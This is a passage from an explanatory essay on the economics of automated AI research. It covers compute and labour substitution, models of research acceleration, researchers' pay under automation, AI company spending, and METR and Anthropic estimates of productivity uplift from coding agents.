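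That last figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for automated research. It leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. The extrapolation also starts from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend.

Many useful ideas have also taken little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half would have been possible with only the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that DeepSeek-V3 came close to the frontier despite its developers' hardware constraints.

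However, Barnett counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, which leaves out many failures and most later tests at scale. The compute used to develop an innovation also rose 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which is still at most a tenth of the hardware used to train frontier models in 2025.

### Can small experiments predict large ones?

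A company can get around a shortage of compute if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size can run a thousand times as many useful ones with the same compute. Their estimate of σ doesn't change if that fraction stays constant over time. But if AI researchers became better at extrapolating from small experiments, the company could run more useful experiments without any new chips.

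Gundlach and colleagues are wary of this solution because an idea that helps a lot at large scale may help only a little in a small test, or even make a small model worse. Researchers could partly address this by testing an idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend, which is how Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage.

Experiments on small models can mislead researchers about large ones, as the history of Chinchilla scaling shows. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Later work found that the rule was off, partly because the researchers had derived it from small models, and the error mattered more as models grew.

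Cunningham (2025) argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if a design's quality were unrelated to that of similar designs, even a very intelligent researcher could only test designs one by one. Thinking can replace testing only to the extent that past results reveal structure in the space of ideas. The elasticity of substitution therefore depends partly on the research problem, and may differ between, say, designing a network and speeding up a known calculation.

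### Data

Better algorithms may also help little if developers run out of good data. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who think most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the data they have.

Developers can also use compute to produce data. Morrison and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 team spent about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data and remove tasks that were too easy for the model to learn from. These chips were weaker than the ones used for training, so the hours are not directly comparable with training hours. In the training specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, 87% of the energy went into generating the model's own attempts at problems.

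Where a program can check the answers, more compute can partly make up for a shortage of data, so progress depends more on compute. Algorithm research is relatively well suited to this because faster programs and lower prediction errors are easy to measure. Data could remain scarce for work that is harder to check, which is one reason broad capabilities might lag behind narrow ones.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

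In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore treats research as a set of tasks, none of which can fully replace another. AI can become more efficient, producing more work per chip on the tasks it already does, or more capable, taking on tasks that only people could do before.

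Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks and gets cheaper without learning any new ones. The human researchers move to the remaining 10%, and those tasks soon limit everything. Research effort then has a ceiling of

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.9, research effort can reach 100 times what the researchers could do alone, but no more. At α = 0.99, the ceiling is 10,000 times. Cheaper AI labour can therefore help enormously for a while, but it can't sustain acceleration unless the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough.

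More capable AI labour also cannot keep progress accelerating on its own. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs another 1,000 people, its total effort cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI learns every task, because new abilities spread the same chips over more tasks. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so sustained acceleration requires a growing research workforce.

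Self-sustaining acceleration thus requires improvements in both capability and efficiency, and the slower one limits its speed. Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon and assumes that AI learns shorter tasks before longer ones. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. For acceleration to sustain itself, the return to research must exceed one for both capability, where it is 3.45, and efficiency, where it is 1.07. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

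These results suggest that AI is learning new research tasks quickly enough, and that the main uncertainty is how fast it gets cheaper to run. But the 49% isn't a probability of acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The model also leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

The capability estimate may also overstate AI's research judgement, or "taste", the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If judgement doesn't improve along with the length of tasks that AI can complete, human researchers could remain a bottleneck for longer. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite is mixed. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both taste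 and execution.

AI with better research taste than any person could also speed up research more than Tadepalli's model allows. Tadepalli counts such AI only as more efficient at a task it already does, and notes that other forecasts give superhuman taste a much larger role.

### When the easy improvements run out

AI agents may make rapid progress at first simply because they find the easy improvements that people have missed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. In their model,

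apples remaining = h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

where h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second the high ones, which only people can reach.

If h is 0.6, agents working alone leave at least 40% of the apples. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, agents can cut the share remaining from 50% to 20%. After that, each extra dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as before. Progress therefore jumps once, then returns to its old pace until a more capable agent arrives.

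Cunningham and Shetty find some support for this pattern in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. All were fairly simple adjustments. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a training method invented by people cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each.

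Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. Running the agent again would not add the same amount. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and tools, where tests need little compute, than at pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale needs a lot.

Even large gains in the easier areas may have a limited effect overall. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI improved that step until it needed no compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts that end unless AI also learns to improve the other step.

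On the other hand, each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, and discoveries by people can create new easy improvements for agents to find. With frequent releases, a series of one-time jumps could look like smooth progress. Progress could even become self-sustaining if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the agents' current reach. For that to happen, each doubling of an agent's ability, as measured by METR's time horizon, would have to produce improvements that more than double the ability of the next generation. Cunningham and Shetty offer this part of the model only as a proof of concept and do not estimate how many such improvements remain.

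## Who gains, the owners of compute or the researchers?

Companies pay most for whatever they are short of, so the input that limits AI research, whether skilled people or chips, tends to earn the most from it. Automation raises the value of tasks that only people can do, but it also leaves fewer of those tasks.

### Pay while AI does part of the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of what automation does to wages across a whole economy. One of these models splits production into tasks, as Tadepalli's model does for research, so it can also describe a laboratory. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research effort is

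R = 1 / (α²/K + (1−α)²/L)

where α is the share of tasks AI can do, L is the number of researchers, and K is the number of researchers whose work the company's AI systems could match on the tasks they can do.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to match 1,000. In a competitive market, a researcher earns the value one more researcher would add. The table shows how pay changes as AI learns more tasks, if the number of chips and the value of research stay the same.

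| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort | Pay per researcher (1 = before AI) | Researchers' share of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 719 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 1,100 | 1.0 | 9% |

Researchers' pay rises at first because the same 100 people concentrate on fewer tasks, all of which are essential to the laboratory. Pay peaks when AI can do about 70% of the laboratory's tasks. By then the researchers' share of income has fallen to 65%, so researchers can be much better paid than before even as the owners of compute receive a growing share. Above about 91%, so few tasks are left only to people that some researchers go back to work that AI can also do. One more person then adds exactly as much as one more AI researcher, and pay returns to its starting level.

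Trammell and Korinek report a similar rise and fall in wages from a model that Korinek and Suh fitted to data on the whole economy. They consider the initial rise robust. The later fall depends on how the transition to full automation unfolds, and the data aren't enough to determine how low wages would end up.

More chips have the opposite effect from more automation. If AI still does 70% of the tasks but the company has ten times as many chips, researchers' pay rises from 4.7 to 10 and their share of income from 65% to 95%. An extra chip is then worth about a fiftieth as much as before, because the tasks that people still do limit progress.

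*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) reaches a compatible result for research in general. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones who devised the growth equation.) In its model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Cunningham and colleagues summarise one implication, which is that bottlenecks lower the value of extra inference compute for research when that compute grows much faster than the human workforce. So if a company buys chips faster than its AI learns new tasks, its researchers gain bargaining power.

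### The cap on a researcher's pay

Once AI can do every task, a company has no reason to pay a researcher more than the cost of running an AI that does the same work. That cost is the price of inference multiplied by the amount of inference the work requires.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the company's Sol model at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written, where a token is a short piece of text. Sol can't do a researcher's whole job, so the token counts below are invented. If a future system at the same price could do the job by reading 40 million tokens and writing 10 million each working day, it would cost $500 a day, or $125,000 for a year of 250 working days. The last column assumes that the cost of the same work falls 3.2-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli estimated from a few open models.

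| Tokens per working day | Cost per day | Cap on yearly pay | Cap two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million read, 10 million written | $500 | $125,000 | $12,000 |
| 400 million read, 100 million written | $5,000 | $1.25 million | $122,000 |
| 4 billion read, 1 billion written | $50,000 | $12.5 million | $1.2 million |

The cap on researchers' pay can therefore start far above current salaries and drop below them within a few years. The first AI that can replace a researcher might be too expensive to affect anyone's pay for a while.

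The price of inference could also rise. If AI can do research, it can probably do many other jobs, and other employers will bid for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world has about 10 million researchers. Even the low estimate of agents would be plenty for research alone, but researchers would have to share the chips with the rest of the economy.

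The simple cap is correct only if a person and an AI would use the company's other resources equally well. In AI research, the most important of these resources is experimental compute. If a researcher directs $10 million of experiments a year and chooses them 10% better than the AI would, the company should be willing to pay about $1 million above the cap. If the AI would choose better by the same margin, the company should be willing to pay only about $1 million below the cap, which could easily be zero.

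Pay can also fall because the chips have better uses. In another model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, capital can serve either as equipment for people or as robots that work alone. When robots become more efficient, the owners turn some equipment into robots, which leaves people with less equipment to work with. If half of the income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to equipment, doubling the robots' efficiency halves wages, unless people become more productive for other reasons. If a third goes to equipment, wages fall by 29%. Researchers' pay could fall in the same way, because a laboratory can use the same chips to run a person's experiments or an AI researcher.

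The cap might not apply to some human work. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's conjecture that people may stay in demand where customers value human contact, and as the final judges of the values AI should follow. For the second reason, companies may want human overseers for automated research, though perhaps not many.

### When scarce compute takes a larger share

Experimental compute's share of income can rise even if the share of automated tasks stays the same. In the production function from the previous section, with equal weights, experimental compute and thinking labour each start with half of the income. The table shows experimental compute's share when its quantity stays fixed and thinking labour becomes more abundant, for example because AI becomes cheaper to run.

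| Elasticity of substitution | At the start | With 10 times the thinking labour | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% | 3% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, almost all the income goes to the owners of the chips used for experiments. At 2, good thinking can replace experiments, so most of the income goes to thinking labour. Researchers wouldn't necessarily gain from that, because AI systems do part of the thinking and also run on chips. At any elasticity, the share going to experimental compute stays at half if it grows tenfold along with thinking labour.

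This makes the financial accounts of AI companies hard to interpret. The share of spending on staff could fall because chips are scarce and expensive, or because they are cheap and replace people easily. Whitfill and Wu found that the staff share fell, but this points to easy replacement only in their baseline estimate.

### How companies divide their spending

Cunningham and colleagues explain why these spending shares are still worth measuring. A company minimizing its costs moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If staff receive 30% of the research budget, 1% more staff should bring 0.3% more research effort. If managers misjudge what their researchers or chips contribute, the shares reflect the managers' beliefs rather than the actual contributions.

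Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. More recently, Epoch AI broke down total spending at three companies. It took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents they published when they went public, and those for Anthropic from press reports.

| Company and period | Total spending | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
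|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

If we count every employee as a researcher and leave out the compute that serves customers, staff received 25% of research spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The true shares must be lower, since both companies also employ people outside research. The same calculation gives 41% for Anthropic, an overestimate both for this reason and because the staff figure includes other costs.

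Anthropic's prospectus shows operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Computing accounted for $7.33 billion of this, three times as much as in 2024. Compute was therefore 58% of the total, not the 70% that Epoch AI's figures imply. The remaining $5.3 billion covers staff, marketing and everything else. If Epoch AI's $4.1 billion for research compute is right, the maximum staff share of research spending rises from 41% to 56%. Staff could therefore now receive either more or less than the third that Cottier and colleagues estimated.

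Growth rates since then suggest more clearly that the owners of compute are gaining more than the researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff grew 2.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range for leading AI companies between 2023 and 2025, average pay would have to rise by 60% a year for staff to keep their share of spending.

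Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi's review of the public filing. Even at a deliberately high guess of $2 million a year per employee, staff would account for only about a fifth of the company's combined spending on staff and compute.

This doesn't show that chips are replacing researchers, because much of the new compute serves customers. A company whose sales grow twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic's did in 2025, needs more chips whether or not it automates any research. Testing the theory would require separate figures for the research budget, along with data on wages and chip prices.

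### A hundredfold rise in six months

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, its use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold.

A hundredfold rise in six months means a doubling roughly every 27 days. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself. It can't have started above 1%, or it would have passed 100%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, in which case AI researchers would still be a minor expense, or from 0.5% to 50%, in which case they would be using half of the chips.

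Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort must be growing faster than the threefold a year they assume, but they keep the assumption because inference is probably still a small part of spending. The size of the gap depends on inference's share, which is unknown. If inference made up 1% of research spending and kept growing 100-fold every half year, total effort would be growing at a rate of about 3.3-fold a year. At 10%, the rate would be almost sevenfold. OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

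The median OpenAI researcher uses about $600 of inference a day at customer prices, which would come to about $150,000 over a working year. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, the median figure was close to zero in February. OpenAI reports that usage at the 90th percentile is more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the same prices, as doubling roughly every month.

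OpenAI's costs are below what customers pay, because customer prices include a profit margin. But chips that run agents for its staff can't serve paying customers, so when chips are scarce, the customer price is a fair measure of what the company gives up.

For some researchers, running their agents already costs the company more than most engineers earn. These researchers' pay is probably still far below the cap, because they direct the agents and the company pays for both. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. It thinks compute may matter more later. This matches the stage of the laboratory model in which researchers' pay is still rising.

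### Pay and hiring

The most sought-after researchers have done well. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in how these offers looked, and very few people get offers that large. In early 2026, Anthropic advertised a software engineering job on Claude Code, its coding tool, with total pay of $320,000 to $560,000 a year.

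Large offers to researchers can make sense even without any automation. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, as Anthropic now does, a $100 million bonus is 0.25% of that spending. A researcher whose ideas make all that compute 0.25% more productive for a year has earned the bonus back. The value of a top researcher therefore rises with the number of chips their ideas apply to, as long as AI can't supply equally good ideas.

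But pay also reflects competition between rich companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Such companies can outbid each other for a few famous people with little effect on their total costs. AI companies continued to recruit each other's stars in 2026, when John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Top pay could therefore rise because a new bidder entered the market or fall because one left, so a change in top pay is weak evidence about what AI can do.

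Junior research engineers should provide a better test, because much of their work consists of well-specified tasks, which agents do best. Trammell and Korinek note that automation can raise the total wage bill while lowering pay for the workers machines replace most easily, if those workers can't acquire the skills still in demand. But AI might also help junior engineers. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2023 study in which AI narrowed the productivity gap between programmers, which would make less experienced people more attractive to hire.

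Job advertisements give a partial view of this market. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

Research's small share of the listings does not necessarily mean that the companies need fewer researchers, because a small share of a long list can still be many jobs. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listings, which implies around 700 in total and about 50 in research. Both companies also had reason to expand sales quickly, because they were finding that customers needed help to use their products. Denain and Hutcheson add that a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

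Their published shares also don't separate junior from senior positions. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, separately for researchers and engineers. A halt in hiring junior engineers while companies still competed for senior researchers would fit partial automation much better than a general rise or fall in pay would.

### What chips cost to rent

The price of compute could help distinguish between the two explanations for a falling staff share. If chips are the scarce input, their rental prices should stay steady or rise even as new chips arrive. If companies use more compute mainly because it is a cheap replacement for people, rental prices should fall relative to wages.

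One large contract gives a rough price for computing capacity. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to the investment site inter.capital, which cites SpaceX's filing. The contract covers the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. According to the news site clawdbytes (2026), Colossus 1 has as much computing capacity as about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

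If Anthropic received only Colossus 1, it would be paying about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, or $5.70 an hour. It also gets capacity in Colossus 2, so the actual price must be lower. If the two parts were equally large, the price would be about $2.85 an hour. The rent also covers buildings and power, so only part of it is a return on chips, and one contract can't show a trend. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, though, so a renegotiated price would give some evidence of which way the market is moving.

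More direct evidence that compute was scarce comes from the spring of 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic was limiting use during peak hours on weekdays. Companies ration their products when they can't or don't want to raise prices enough to reduce demand to the available supply. But the shortage was partly a choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was better to lose some customers than to overestimate demand and bankrupt the company. Demand from both customers and research contributed to the shortage, so it is evidence that chips were valuable, but not that experiments were the bottleneck in research.

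AI companies rent much of their compute, so a good part of what it earns goes to others. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of the gain from scarce compute may also go to memory manufacturers. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. For researchers who receive part of their pay in shares, automation could lower the value of their work while raising the value of their shares.

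## Have AI researchers become more productive?

Companies' spending on coding agents shows what they expect from the agents, but not how much the agents increase research output. The usual measure is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a person or team. Nobody can observe what the same person would have produced without AI, so researchers estimate uplift from experiments, people's own judgement, or records such as the amount of code written.

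### Two trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Most developers who used AI worked with Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

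The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The projects were also a hard setting for AI, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, strict quality standards, and developers who knew the code very well. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

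METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

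Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI then cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the long task from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

Other people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned by coin flip to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

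METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on interviews and on the likely direction of the bias, since the measured times are consistent with no effect. METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method on 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave a time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13. The records cover only tasks that people had chosen to give to an agent, so METR describes the method as a way to find an upper bound.

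### Speed and value

People can save a lot of time on their tasks without producing much more of value. METR (2026) tried to measure the two separately in a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026 and published in May. Respondents estimated how much longer their work would have taken without AI. They also answered questions about value, such as how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them.

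The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. On the three questions about value, the median gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3-fold a year earlier, and expected it to reach 2.5-fold by March 2027.

METR had expected reported gains in speed to be higher than gains in value because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on the same work as before, without AI. In the other four hours, the researcher uses AI to build dashboards and tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's tasks would have taken 116 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 2.9 times. But if the dashboards and tools are only worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's work has risen by just 10%.

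Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that could be inspected, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or too influenced by the trial's results.

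The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that people find them useful. But this is a poor measure of output, because most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. METR still considers average gains of this size plausible.

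### Code and self-reports at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase, up from low single digits before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

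Some of the additional code is for work that people would never have got round to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but four years of labour is not a good measure of their value, since Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them.

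Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI increases their productivity have risen quickly. In an earlier survey, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce the counting of low-value extra work. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

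The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates come from informal Slack polls and from interviews, which METR reviewed during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains in the company's speed.

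METR (2026) had already raised similar objections in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking managers about the value their employees produce, because managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

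The rise from four to 12 is still some evidence that the newer models help more, if people's biases stayed about the same. But the biases may well have grown, because the more of their work people do with AI, the harder it is for them to imagine doing it without AI.

### What eight times as much code implies

Growth in the amount of code written can overstate growth in research. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and researchers also have to choose questions, interpret results and wait for experiments. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code changes in 2025 and was on course for roughly 14 billion in 2026, but programmers are unlikely to have become 14 times as productive.

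Tests of code quality can also mislead. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic's figure is better in this respect because it counts only merged code, although Claude now reviews that code too.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise is informative despite these problems. Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else. In the simplest version,

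uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on it, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help at all with the rest of their work.

One might object that extra code is of little use if the other work doesn't speed up. Kwa therefore also uses the constant-elasticity function, in which

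U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here U is uplift, g is how much faster AI makes coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. The table shows what an eightfold increase in code implies at different elasticities if researchers originally spent half their time coding.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
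|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 |

Uplift hardly changes from row to row. If other work is a severe bottleneck, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free nearly half their time for the other work. If code can easily replace other work, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding. The two effects almost cancel when M is close to e², or 7.4.

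The same reasoning rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every piece of research requires code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, even instant coding would let researchers do only twice as much of each, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much code.

However, the estimate is much more sensitive to β than to σ. Kwa set β to 50% because that was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. At 30%, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before coding agents became common.

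AI may also make code longer than it needs to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is about the middle of that range, its output of useful code has risen only 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, this lowers uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

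Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones.

A harder problem is that the calculation assumes researchers divide their time sensibly. If they write code because it has become easy or fun, the amount they write is a poor measure of its value. People at METR, for instance, have used AI to build a tool that displays how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Some of this code is useful, but few people would have written it by hand.

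Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, so an eightfold rise in code would correspond to somewhat more than a doubling of each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's argument. Still, the argument shows that the 4x and 8x figures can't be dismissed as noise. For the uplift to be well below two, much of the code would have to be padded or nearly useless, or researchers must have done much less coding before AI than Kwa assumes.

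### From a faster researcher to a faster project

Suppose a project takes ten weeks. A researcher spends four of them writing code, three waiting for training runs, and three planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project still takes 6.3 weeks, so the researcher finishes only 1.6 times as fast. Instant coding would raise this to 1.7. The researcher can start other projects while waiting, which raises personal output, but those projects need chips for their own experiments and don't speed up the first one.

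Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the pace of research at a whole company. The pace is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. This is the earlier production function with an elasticity of substitution of one. If compute is fixed, the formula implies that an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and that doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5.

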